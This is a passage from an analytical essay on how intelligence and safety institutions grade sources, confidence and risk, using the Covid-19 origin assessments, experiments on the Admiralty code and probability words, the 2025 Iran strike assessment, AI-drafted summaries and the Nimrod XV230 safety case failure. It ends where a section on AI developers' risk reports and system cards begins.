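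Some details supported the case for an accident. WIV had experimented on SARS-like coronaviruses in laboratories at the second-lowest of four biosafety levels, despite warnings that this was dangerous. Other details weakened that case. Several researchers had been ill in autumn 2019, but some of their symptoms did not fit Covid-19, and the agencies had no indication that any had gone to hospital because of symptoms that did. The press report that preceded Biden's order had made the illnesses sound like much stronger evidence of an accident.

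The CIA's change, announced in January 2025, is the clearest case of a new conclusion drawn from old evidence. A source told NBC News that analysts had reviewed existing information and had no new intelligence, according to ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that Biden's national security adviser had ordered the review and that the CIA's director, William Burns, had told analysts to be more decisive. Erdman testified that in November 2024 the CIA's leaders told analysts they had to choose.

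The National Intelligence Council recorded the CIA's new position in a memo dated 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. John Ratcliffe, who took over the CIA late that month, had long believed in a laboratory leak and wanted the agency "off the sidelines", but he did not cause the change he published. In the memo, described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the council wrote that the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position" after looking again at earlier reporting, open sources and expert advice. That explanation does not identify any fact that the CIA had begun to weigh differently. The council also wrote that two agencies had changed some confidence levels "because of new reporting", but officials redacted the agencies' names and the reporting.

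Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly reached a similar conclusion in 2020. Hart cites German press reports from March 2025 but does not give the service's evidence or reasoning, so the conclusion adds little to the American estimates.

Most of the material that emerged in 2026 was old. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report dated 27 May 2020 found that conditions at WIV were ripe for an accident, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. Erdman said the agencies had put the report in a classified annex to the 2021 review. The report should have been easier to find, but it concerns the opportunity for an accident, which the review's public text already covered. The remaining records are still in dispute. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported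 in November that a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could not release more.

### Is a low-confidence judgement worth publishing?

A president may have to make policy before China opens its files, so it helps to know which way the analysts lean. An agency that calls itself "undecided" may also be concealing its analysts' opinions. Erdman testified that in late 2022 eight of the ten people on the CIA's Covid team favoured a laboratory incident, mostly with low confidence. He said managers later changed the agency's line to "we may never precisely know". If he is right, a low-confidence judgement would have told readers more about what the analysts thought than the neutral statement. He also argued that analysts should not wait for a perfect answer, which is reasonable because policymakers seldom can.

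The objection to making undecided analysts choose is that it gives readers another agency to count without giving anyone more evidence. Hart reported the confidence levels accurately, but still called the laboratory theory "the working view of three U.S. intelligence agencies". When agencies share most of their reporting, their positions are not independent evidence, and some of those positions may be fragile. According to Erdman, the council's view in 2021 came from a vote of five to one.

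The importance of an agency's leaning towards one explanation also depends on the decision being made. If both explanations are plausible, governments have good reason to make laboratories safer and to regulate the wildlife trade, and a move from 45 to 55 per cent in the probability of either explanation should not change these policies much. Punishing China for an accident would require far stronger grounds than any agency has claimed. The 2021 review was therefore useful mainly because it set out the arguments and identified the missing evidence alongside the judgements. The CIA's 2025 change of position was less useful because the agency disclosed its new judgement without explaining what had led to it.

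Readers can misunderstand the confidence label, a problem that experimenters have studied, but they can also miss it altogether. ASCP, in January 2025, and FOX 5 DC's *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* (2025) both included "low confidence" in the text but left it out of the headline. FOX 5 DC's headline also changed "more likely" than a natural origin to "likely", which on the American scale means at least 55 per cent. Its term "lab leak" is narrower than the "research-related incident" in the council's memo.

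Headlines about the 2023 report leaned the other way. Rappler's headline for a Reuters story, *No direct evidence COVID started in Wuhan lab*, kept the qualifier "direct". Mateus's headline on a socialist website dropped it, although ODNI had described unsafe practices that count as circumstantial evidence. DW had avoided the dispute in October 2021 with the headline *US says coronavirus not developed as biological weapon*, a point on which every agency agreed. Outside reviewers of the draft had advised the council to emphasise points of agreement.

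ODNI itself abandoned the labels in June 2026, when Gabbard released a collection of documents titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* as she left office. The title presents a laboratory origin as fact, but the agencies had still reached no definitive conclusion, according to *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026). Anthony Fauci, the former health official accused in the release, has denied misleading Congress or covering up the virus's origins.

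That same week, ODNI (2026) released the council's January 2025 memo in response to a lawsuit, with redactions by ODNI and seven other agencies and departments. The released memo showed that the CIA now favoured a research-related incident as the explanation, but officials had blacked out the sentence "CIA has low confidence in this judgment" and did not restore it until November.

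## Evidence on whether the grading rules work

A label such as "B2", "likely" or "low confidence" helps only if the writer and the reader take it to mean the same thing, and if reports with better labels are true more often. Researchers have tested the first condition since the 1960s, usually with small groups of officers and invented reports. They have seldom tested the second, because that requires knowing whether the reports were true.

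### The letter and the number

In the 1960s J. D. Baker and two colleagues examined how officers on a US Army field exercise used the two-part source code. Samet (1975) summarised their results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports had a grade. Of the graded reports, 87 per cent had a letter and a number in matching positions on their scales, such as A1 or C3, and 74 per cent were graded B2.

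Some matching is expected, since reliable sources tend to bring true reports. But readers learn very little from a code with 36 possible grades if three reports in four get the same one. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study the methods of intelligence analysis, suggested in 2019 that B2 is the safest grade for an officer who may have to defend it, because it lets the officer recommend the report without sounding too sure.

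Baker then compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The letters differed about one time in seven and the numbers about half the time. A flow diagram of simple questions did not help the officers reach the right grade.

Samet tested whether the scales themselves were to blame. He gave 37 Army captains the same paper exercises twice, two weeks apart. They chose the report more likely to be true from each of 100 pairs, estimated how often a given letter would accompany a given number, and assigned a probability to each grade. Only about a quarter treated the letter and the number as independent. When they judged whether a report was true, the number influenced them much more than the letter. Each captain was fairly consistent, but different captains gave the same grade very different probabilities. These results probably make the code look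 better than it is, because Samet had excluded 12 other officers whose answers were incoherent.

Samet also raised a case in which a few sources confirm one another's highly improbable story. An officer could defend rating it 1 ("confirmed by other sources") or 5 ("improbable"), because the first describes the evidence and the second describes a conclusion about it. He suggested replacing the code with a single probability that the report is true, which would take the source's record into account. That would remove the ambiguity, but it would also combine trust in the source with the other grounds for believing the report. If the source turned out to be a liar, a later reader couldn't tell how much of an "80 per cent" had come from trusting him.

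Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw grades without any report attached and rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The analysts thought a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) was more likely to be accurate than an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5). Yet they rated A5 as more trustworthy than E1, although that question was also about the information and not the source.

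The same experiments cast doubt on a 2023 finding by Mandel and others that analysts answered more consistently on a repeat test when the letter and the number agreed. When Kelly and colleagues measured inconsistency with a different formula, the pattern disappeared from both the new data and the old. They called the evidence inconclusive.

None of these experiments tested whether B2 reports are true more often than C3 reports.

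### Words with and without numbers

The probability scales have had better tests. In a 2019 online study, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people sentences containing the American terms and asked what probability each conveyed. When readers had no guidance, their answers matched the official range 32 per cent of the time. When the sentence included the range, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66 per cent of the time. Neither a table that readers could open in another window nor a note that appeared when they moved the mouse over the term made much difference.

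According to ODNI, the National Intelligence Council has explained its terms in a separate text box, which resembles the formats that failed. Even when the numbers were in the sentence, a third of the answers were wrong, so the problem Kent found with "serious possibility" remains.

Budescu and other researchers found much the same with the probability terms used in international climate reports. In samples from 24 countries, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, and putting numbers beside the words reduced the error. Researchers have also drawn up numerical ranges that reflect how people already use each term. In tests on climate science and intelligence, readers understood these better than the official ranges, including those of the National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

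In 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested a version of PHIA's worry about false precision on national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather information. But when the professionals made their own estimates, using numbers increased overconfidence, mainly among the poorer forecasters.

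### Three meanings of confidence

Nobody can run the same test on "moderate confidence", because the term has no agreed meaning to compare the answers with. The National Intelligence University researchers who complained about this in 2019 noticed that most products seemed to default to "moderate". They quoted an analyst who thought the agencies were using one scale for "concepts that require at least two scales". They asked their readers to choose among four options: write better guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

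In 2018, Friedman and Zeckhauser argued that "confidence" mixes three things, and that analysts should report each separately. To illustrate these with the Sylvanian telephone call, suppose analysts put a 70 per cent probability on the "special goods" being chemical shells.

- Reliability of the evidence is how good the material behind the estimate is. Here it is one intercept on a poor line and an old inspection record.
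- Range of reasonable opinion is how far sensible colleagues with the same file might differ. They might all say between 65 and 75 per cent, or anything from 30 to 90.
- Responsiveness to new information is how far the estimate could move soon. A photograph of the convoy, due tomorrow, might push it to 20 or to 95 per cent.

The third is the most useful to a minister with a deadline, who has a reason to wait if tomorrow's photograph could settle the question but not if nothing more is coming. The minister can't work out which situation applies from a single word like "low".

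Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people could use these distinctions. In one experiment, each of the three affected how national security professionals evaluated a high-stakes decision. In another, people with little experience of estimating could distinguish them when making political forecasts. These results are encouraging, but persuading rival agencies to adopt three labels is harder than answering a survey. The agencies have failed to define even one label, and analysts following ICD 203 are still asked for a single confidence level.

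### The damage assessment of June 2025

On 22 June 2025 American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Within hours President Trump announced that Iran's enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later CNN and The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), in an early assessment, had found that the strikes set the nuclear programme back by only a few months. The DIA called the assessment preliminary and low-confidence, and said it would refine it as more intelligence arrived.

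Officials used the low-confidence label to rebut the assessment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed that the assessment was preliminary and made with low confidence, and attacked reporters for the weight they had given it. He was right that it deserved caution, but low confidence in a setback of months is not evidence for a setback of years. The White House press secretary had called the assessment "flat-out wrong", which requires much stronger grounds than saying it is too early to know. Trump claimed obliteration without stating a confidence level, before anyone could have examined the damage deep underground.

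On 25 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, cited new intelligence from a "historically reliable" source that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In effect he publicly graded the source near the top of the Admiralty scale, but he gave no grade for the information, no likelihood and no confidence level. His statement did not necessarily contradict the DIA's, because a wrecked plant may take years to rebuild, while a weapons programme could recover sooner if enriched uranium and centrifuges survived elsewhere.

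The first news stories reported that the assessment was early and could change. "Low confidence" became prominent mainly after officials began to cite it, so many readers first encountered the phrase as an argument against the assessment rather than part of it. In early July the Pentagon gave its own estimate of one to two years. Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director in August but did not publicly give the assessment as the reason.

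Friedman and Zeckhauser's distinctions would have clarified the dispute. The DIA's confidence was low largely because the assessment was only days old. Satellite images, intercepts and agents' reports could soon change it, so a reader would have gained a lot by waiting. The agencies in the Covid-19 review also had low confidence, but further evidence was unlikely to arrive soon, so waiting would have helped very little.

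### Scoring a whole product

In the United States, analysts also grade other analysts' papers on how well they follow ICD 203. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how ODNI's evaluators grade a random sample of papers each year. Two graders separately score each tradecraft standard from 0 to 3, then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third grader reviews the result. The DIA has a similar system, in which the graders come from a different division and may know little about the subject.

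Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested whether such scores are repeatable. Fifteen raters used a rubric based on ICD 203 to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Despite training, individual raters agreed poorly. Combining several raters' scores was much more reliable, and they recommended using at least three raters. Tim van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, thought this justified "cautious optimism" about the official method, which also uses three people.

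The researchers, though, combined independent scores, so one rater's severity could offset another's leniency. ODNI's first two graders talk until they agree, and the more forceful one may get their way. Real papers are also harder to judge than invented problems.

Raters could agree with each other and still be measuring the wrong thing. Marcoci's raters said afterwards that the method encouraged box-ticking, and van Gelder gives the standard on separating information from assumptions and judgements as an example. To apply that standard properly, a rater has to work out what the writer assumed, including anything the writer left unstated. A tired rater may just look for phrases such as "we assume" and "we judge" and give more points the more often they appear. Graded that way, the passage about aluminium tubes in the 2002 estimate would have scored well.

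Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, used puzzles that contained all the information needed to solve them, so there was a known standard for good reasoning. According to van Gelder, scores from the official scale broadly matched the scores project members gave using another method. This is a fairly weak check, because the researchers had assumed that their own colleagues were experts. Thorburn and colleagues, whom Riehle cites, deny that the ratings are a valid measure of rigour.

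The scores have risen over time. In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then a senior DIA official, said they showed a steady improvement in the agency's papers. The rise may reflect better analysis, or analysts may have learned what the graders look for.

### Were the analysts right?

ODNI's evaluators do not normally score the standard on accurate judgements, because accuracy is so difficult to establish. Britain's JIC tried in 1951, when it reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions and found 25 correct, three wrong and eight "not yet proved incorrect". The count covered only warnings the JIC had written, so it left out the failures to foresee the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea. The reviewers also admitted that they had sometimes worded judgements "somewhat equivocally", which left a wide margin for error.

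American estimators attempted similar reviews from 1955. One of them, Abbot Smith, had hoped to mark each judgement right or wrong and work out an average, but concluded this was impossible.

Mandel and Alan Barnes came closer in 2014, with a study of 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government assessment unit. Barnes had directed the division, so it was important that two outside experts, rather than its staff, judged whether the forecast events had happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would occur from those that would not. Riehle puts their false-negative rate at 5 per cent and their false-positive rate at 7 per cent. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

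The outside experts could clearly score only about 80 per cent of the forecasts because the rest were too ambiguous. The study also had no comparison group working without standards, so it cannot show that rules made the analysts accurate. The forecasts were about future events, many of them fairly easy to predict. Most of the failures over Iraq were about existing facts that Saddam Hussein was hiding, and a good record of forecasting elections and coups may be weak evidence that analysts can judge such facts.

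ODNI's evaluators have occasionally scored accuracy on request. In a declassified 2016 report on the Office of Naval Intelligence, they judged that 87 per cent of forecasts across the agencies "tested accurate", compared with about 56 per cent of the Navy's. They also classed 45 per cent of judgements as unclear, so the percentages depend heavily on what they decided to count.

The vague wording also undermines comparisons between methods. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that a prediction market for American intelligence staff forecast more accurately than the agencies' finished reports. But the reports rarely gave numbers, so five analysts had to infer the probabilities from the text. Their inferences closely followed their own opinions, and their personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The reports may therefore have been less accurate than the market, or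 only harder to interpret.

In the best direct test, more rigorous analysis did not produce more accurate judgements. Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts trained to use analysis of competing hypotheses, the technique American agencies applied to Covid-19, with analysts from the same cohort without that training. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in its conclusions. Correcting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across several analysts, cut the average error by 61 per cent. Combining people's judgements helped more than instructing them, as it did with Marcoci's raters.

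A later study by Karvetski and colleagues offers some support for the rules. It examined the written reasons people gave in forecasting tournaments and found that the best forecasters more often weighed conflicting arguments and compared the case with similar past ones. The first of these practices is part of the analysis of alternatives that ICD 203 requires. But the forecasters' skill may be what leads them to write this way, in which case requiring others to do the same might achieve little.

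### What experiments say about deadlines

Very few studies directly test how deadlines affect intelligence work, and none of the experiments described here varied how long analysts had. The testimony from the Iraq and Russia cases is based on memory, and some of the people who gave it had an interest in blaming time pressure.

The evidence from general psychology is firmer. In 1983 Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found that time pressure made people rely more on the first information they received, on ethnic stereotypes and on an initial number they had been given. This fits the way NSA's hurried team read the Tonkin intercepts after hearing reports of an attack. But they studied people doing laboratory tasks, not professional analysts working with sources, editors and rules.

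The rest of the evidence is argument. In *Judgment Under Tempo* (2026), Edmondson writes that digital systems that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He is a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, so he knows the conditions he describes. He also says the pressure rarely shows up as immediate error. If so, its effects would be hard to detect without a deliberate test.

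Duffield, a Royal Air Force officer, argues in *Analytic Standards in the Context of Military Intelligence* (2024) that the standards suit large strategic papers better than work close to the fighting. There, a small team may plan and carry out an operation in under 24 hours, and nobody may be free to review a draft. Duffield therefore wants armed forces to accredit analysts as well as check what they write. This is sensible if analysts keep their good habits when rushed, but that also needs testing.

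The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same file, allow one group two hours and the other two weeks, and count how many assumptions and source caveats each group put on the front page. They could then give the hurried group more time and see whether it added the caveats it had left out.

### Summaries that nobody wrote

Artificial intelligence could remove much of the time pressure because it can draft a summary in seconds. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. The outlet lists open questions, including how to source such work and how to distinguish a machine's synthesis from an analyst's judgement.

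The main danger, as SC Media describes it, is that a generated summary can reproduce the form of graded analysis, including phrases such as "we assess with moderate confidence", without recording which source supports which sentence. A list of sources at the end doesn't solve this. For example, a program given the Sylvanian intercept and the old inspection record might write, "We assess with moderate confidence that chemical shells have left the depot", and list both documents. A reader could not tell that neither document reports this, or whether the word "moderate" had any basis.

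People have lost this link without machines, as NSA did with its merged Tonkin translation, but one of the agency's linguists could later recall how the team had reached its reading. A program may be able to explain its wording on request, but the explanation may not reflect how it chose the words. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, makes the related point that confident language and structured arguments can mimic human reasoning and make real understanding harder to judge.

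If tired raters give credit for phrasing, as Marcoci's raters feared, a program that writes fluently could score well on ICD 203 with very little analysis. This concern is plausible but so far unmeasured, since SC Media offers no data on how often it happens.

It proposes giving a source for each judgement in a generated product and a basis for each confidence level, and marking what the program retrieved separately from what it inferred. These fields would help only if somebody checked them. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines that attached citations to individual sentences. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are now very old, and newer ones may do much better. But the audit shows that a program can cite a source for every sentence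 and still leave the reader to check whether the source supports it.

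## The Nimrod aircraft safety case, 2004 to 2009

In several dangerous industries, and lately in AI, engineers write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that sets out how the evidence is supposed to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, the ASEMS guidance for staff at Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), covers assumptions, caveats, review and sign-off. On paper, it separates evidence from judgement more strictly than ICD 203 does. But the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft missed a fire risk that later killed 14 people.

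### Claims, argument, evidence and assumptions

Suppose a courier firm has to show that its vans are safe. A small part of its safety case might look like this:

- Main claim: the van is acceptably safe for delivering parcels in the city.
- Argument: the van is safe if the firm has every serious hazard under control, and the serious hazards are fire, brake failure and shifting loads.
- Claim about fire: leaking petrol is very unlikely to reach the hot exhaust pipe.
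- Evidence: a photograph of the metal shield between the fuel line and the exhaust, and two years of workshop records with no leaks.
- Assumptions: mechanics refit the shield after every repair and write down every leak they find.
- Context: city driving, with a service every six months.

The claims are judgements, and the photograph and records serve as source reports. A reader who doubts the main claim can follow the argument down to its weakest step, which here is probably the assumption about record-keeping, because a van can leak without anyone writing it down. The firm also assumes, without listing it, that there are only three serious hazards.

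Real safety cases have many more layers. The *Tornado MAR Safety Case* (2004), written for another RAF aircraft, calls its claims goals, and each extra digit in a goal's number marks one level further down. Goal 111214 is that competent MOD people and organisations have evaluated the aircraft's modifications. An engineer can support that goal with signatures and job titles, but those don't show that the evaluation was right.

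The organisation that designs or runs a system usually writes its safety case. An independent adviser should check it, and a regulator or customer accepts it or sends it back. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) explains why operators should own the document. In one of his examples, concentrating the available water where it mattered would have worked much better than following an apparently sensible regulation. An operator who knows the installation can make that choice, but somebody has to check the operator's reasoning.

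### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 took off to support coalition forces in southern Afghanistan. According to the Defence Secretary's statement in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007), the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay about 90 seconds after the aircraft finished taking on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning.

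Enemy forces were nearby, so investigators had little time at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF board of inquiry worked from photographs and recovered recording equipment. It concluded that escaped fuel had most likely caught fire on a hot pipe in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near where the wing meets the fuselage. The fuel had probably reached the pipe through a gap between two types of insulation, according to the MOD's announcement in Wired-Gov (2007).

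Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, examined the wider causes of the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. In its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he distinguished what he was sure of from what he thought likely. He had "no doubt" that the hot pipe was the source of ignition, but wrote only that the fuel had "most likely" overflowed during refuelling. He considered a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source of the fuel.

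BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is strictly true of the fuel's source, but an overflow and a leaking coupling would both have put fuel beside the same hot pipe, so the safety case should have covered the danger. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, the company also accepted full responsibility for failings in its work on the safety review and apologised.

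The danger had built up over twenty years. In about 1969 the designers fitted a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. In about 1979 engineers connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct, and in about 1989 they made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to catch flaws that had been dormant for years. He stated as fact that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash, but that is also a judgement.

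### Work presented as complete

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Regulations did not make safety cases compulsory for military aircraft until September 2002.

| Organisation | Its job | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | Rushed the work and did not disclose how much remained |
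| Nimrod Integrated Project Team, part of the MOD | Managed the project, accepted BAE's work and wrote the third phase | Gave the job to a relatively junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports |

BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". At least one hazard was in both groups, so the two figures cannot be added together. Many of the entries contained only a vague recommendation for "further work". Yet at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the task was finished and ready for signature. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained.

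He wrote that BAE had cut corners and that the MOD was under severe financial pressure. The MOD's logistics organisation had orders to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. Haste and tight budgets can explain why engineers hadn't assessed every hazard by the handover, but not why BAE's engineers didn't tell the meeting, since they had already marked the unfinished entries and could have given a count.

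The fire also came two years after the handover, so there was time to catch the mistake. In November 2004, while the project team was still working on the third phase, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### Hazard H73

The safety case listed the fatal danger as Hazard H73. An inspector looking into the bay could have seen most of what made it dangerous. SPE describes a duct running along the bottom of the bay, where spilled fuel could pool, close to a tangle of fuel pipes with many couplings, any of which might leak. The duct carried air at about 400 degrees Celsius, according to Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*.

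BAE had not properly assessed hazard H73 and left it open and unclassified, so a careful reader would at least have learned that the work was unfinished. The project team then graded the hazard "Tolerable". Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that it had rated an explosion in the dry bay "improbable". He said the rating should have been higher and that a higher rating would have led to further action, Army Technology reported.

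There is some doubt about when the hazards were graded. In a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber referred to a meeting in August 2004 that identified and categorised hazards. Haddon-Cave found that, after BAE's handover, the project team had graded the outstanding hazards.

Safety engineers normally grade a hazard by its severity and likelihood. An explosion in flight has the highest severity, so the "Tolerable" grade depended on the word "improbable". In an aircraft safety document, "improbable" means that something should hardly ever happen, which is a far lower probability than the word means on the American intelligence scale.

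The rating could be right only if fuel hardly ever escaped into the bay, if it drained away before it reached the duct, or if the insulation kept it off the hot metal. Somebody could have checked each of these conditions. The third was false if the board of inquiry was right about the gap in the insulation.

The first was doubtful too. In the online forum thread *Nimrod Information*, Tappers Dad (2007) copied a minister's answer to Parliament that crews had reported 25 fuel leaks on Nimrods in the six months from October 2006. The minister said these had not compromised safety. The count includes leaks anywhere on the aircraft, and people were probably looking harder after the crash. Even so, 25 leaks in six months is a lot for a small fleet, and Haddon-Cave found that nobody had monitored the trend in leaks or analysed past duct failures before the crash.

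The reassuring part of the entry came from assumptions, although what an inspector could see in the bay suggested danger. The rating "Tolerable" did not show readers whether an engineer had calculated the risk or guessed it.

### Thirty years of safe flying

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a "general malaise". Because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as a form to fill in. Their assumption was much like the presumption about hidden weapons in the 2002 estimate on Iraq, except that it made people less worried rather than more.

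A long record without a fire is evidence of safety, but it cannot show that catastrophic fires are rare enough. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without one, a standard statistical rule allows an engineer to be 95 per cent sure only that the true rate is below about three in 300,000 hours, or one in 100,000. A fleet flying 10,000 hours a year could therefore still have a catastrophic fire every ten years on average. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft stays the same. The Nimrod had aged, and its permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, so most of its 30-year record provided little evidence about the risk from refuelling.

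The assumption also changed what the authors looked for, because people who have to prove that an old aircraft is safe tend to search the records for support. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the work became an "archaeological" exercise, which the MOD accepted with little challenge. Eight years after his review, Haddon-Cave (2017) was still warning the nuclear industry about "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

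He wanted the MOD to write these documents itself and call them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from what might kill somebody. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles, which spell "SHAPED": succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. A Risk Case is meant to give reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing them further would take grossly disproportionate effort.

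A shorter safety case would probably have helped with the Nimrod, because it is hard to hide that 40 per cent of the hazards are open in a paper its signatory can read in an hour. Renaming the safety case a "Risk Case" would have helped less, because the word "Tolerable" could appear in it just as easily. Haddon-Cave's proposal for an independent Military Airworthiness Authority seems more important, since it would stop the MOD's project teams from accepting work they had commissioned and partly written.

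### Whether a strong reviewer is enough

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the fault is in the method. When she advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many people were proposing safety cases for American drilling. She studied them and opposed making them the basis of regulation. In an email to other safety engineers, Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, put confirmation bias first among her reasons. An author asked to show that something is safe will notice the evidence for that conclusion. She also considered most of the published safety cases she had seen to be incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

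Defenders of the method reply that the bias is a reason for tough reviewers. A participant in the same *NYTimes* discussion agreed that safety cases cannot replace competent review and that they increase the need for adversarial review, but he maintained that every way of assuring safety needs strong review. He also thought an explicit argument might help engineers who have some freedom in how they apply a standard. By his account, Leveson thought detailed rules would leave reviewers with less to do. That seems right for familiar equipment, where an inspector can check a valve against a standard, but rules help much less with a new design, for which nobody has written them yet.

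Wilkinson, reviewing Leveson's paper, complained that she had given the Nimrod too much weight and referred to "what was called a safety case regime". His objection has some merit. A North Sea oil company submits its safety case to an outside regulator, while the Nimrod's project team was BAE's customer, wrote the last phase itself and decided what to accept. But the project also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which signed without reading the reports. If defenders of the method blame every failure on weak review, no accident could count against it. They need to say beforehand what a strong review involves. At a minimum, the reviewers should have read the reports and be able to refuse to sign without losing their next contract.

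Other regulators have taken the criticism seriously but still use safety cases. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors a guide to them that includes an appendix on the shortcomings found in the Nimrod safety case.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The usual evidence that safety cases work comes from the North Sea, where Britain introduced them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. According to Zotov, major accidents kept recurring before the change and have since stopped. This before-and-after comparison is encouraging, but it covers only one place, and the disaster led operators to change many things at once. Major accidents are also rare enough that luck may partly explain their absence.

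Leveson's paper made a claim about accident rates that, if true, would have weakened the case for offshore safety cases. Wilkinson found that she had not substantiated it and that published North Sea data did not support it. This removes an argument against safety cases, but the same data can't show what the accident rate would have been without them.

Habli (2020) and two co-authors, who work on safety cases themselves, found much research on how to structure and review safety cases but very little on whether they work. Nobody had systematically collected the claims made for the method or begun a programme to test each one. The three researchers also considered confirmation bias a credible objection, and their view carries more weight because they are sympathetic to the method.

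Experience in medicine is still too limited to fill the gap. Sujan (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and argued that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that they are safe enough. This is close to Haddon-Cave's idea of a Risk Case. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examined the first documented attempt to use the method in healthcare, at several sites. Such a case study can show how staff use a safety case, but it isn't designed to measure whether fewer patients come to harm.

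The RAF's experience after the review suggests that it needed to do more than rewrite the documents. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson studied RAF personnel in 2010 and 2011 and again in 2016. In the earlier period, they found that fear of litigation, a "can-do" culture, routine rule-breaking and a shortage of safety expertise held back change.

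## Risk reports and safety cases for advanced AI, 2025 and 2026

In 2024 several groups of researchers proposed that AI developers write safety cases for their most capable models, much as oil companies do for their offshore platforms. By the end of 2026 leading developers were publishing long documents about the dangers of their models. These documents combine measurements with the opinions of the developer's own staff, and the developer decides what to withhold.

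### What developers publish

A system card comes out with a new model and describes the developer's tests and the safeguards it added. In a risk report, the developer uses the tests and other evidence to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes both. OpenAI described the dangers of GPT-6 Astra, its main model of 2026, in a system card and several shorter announcements.

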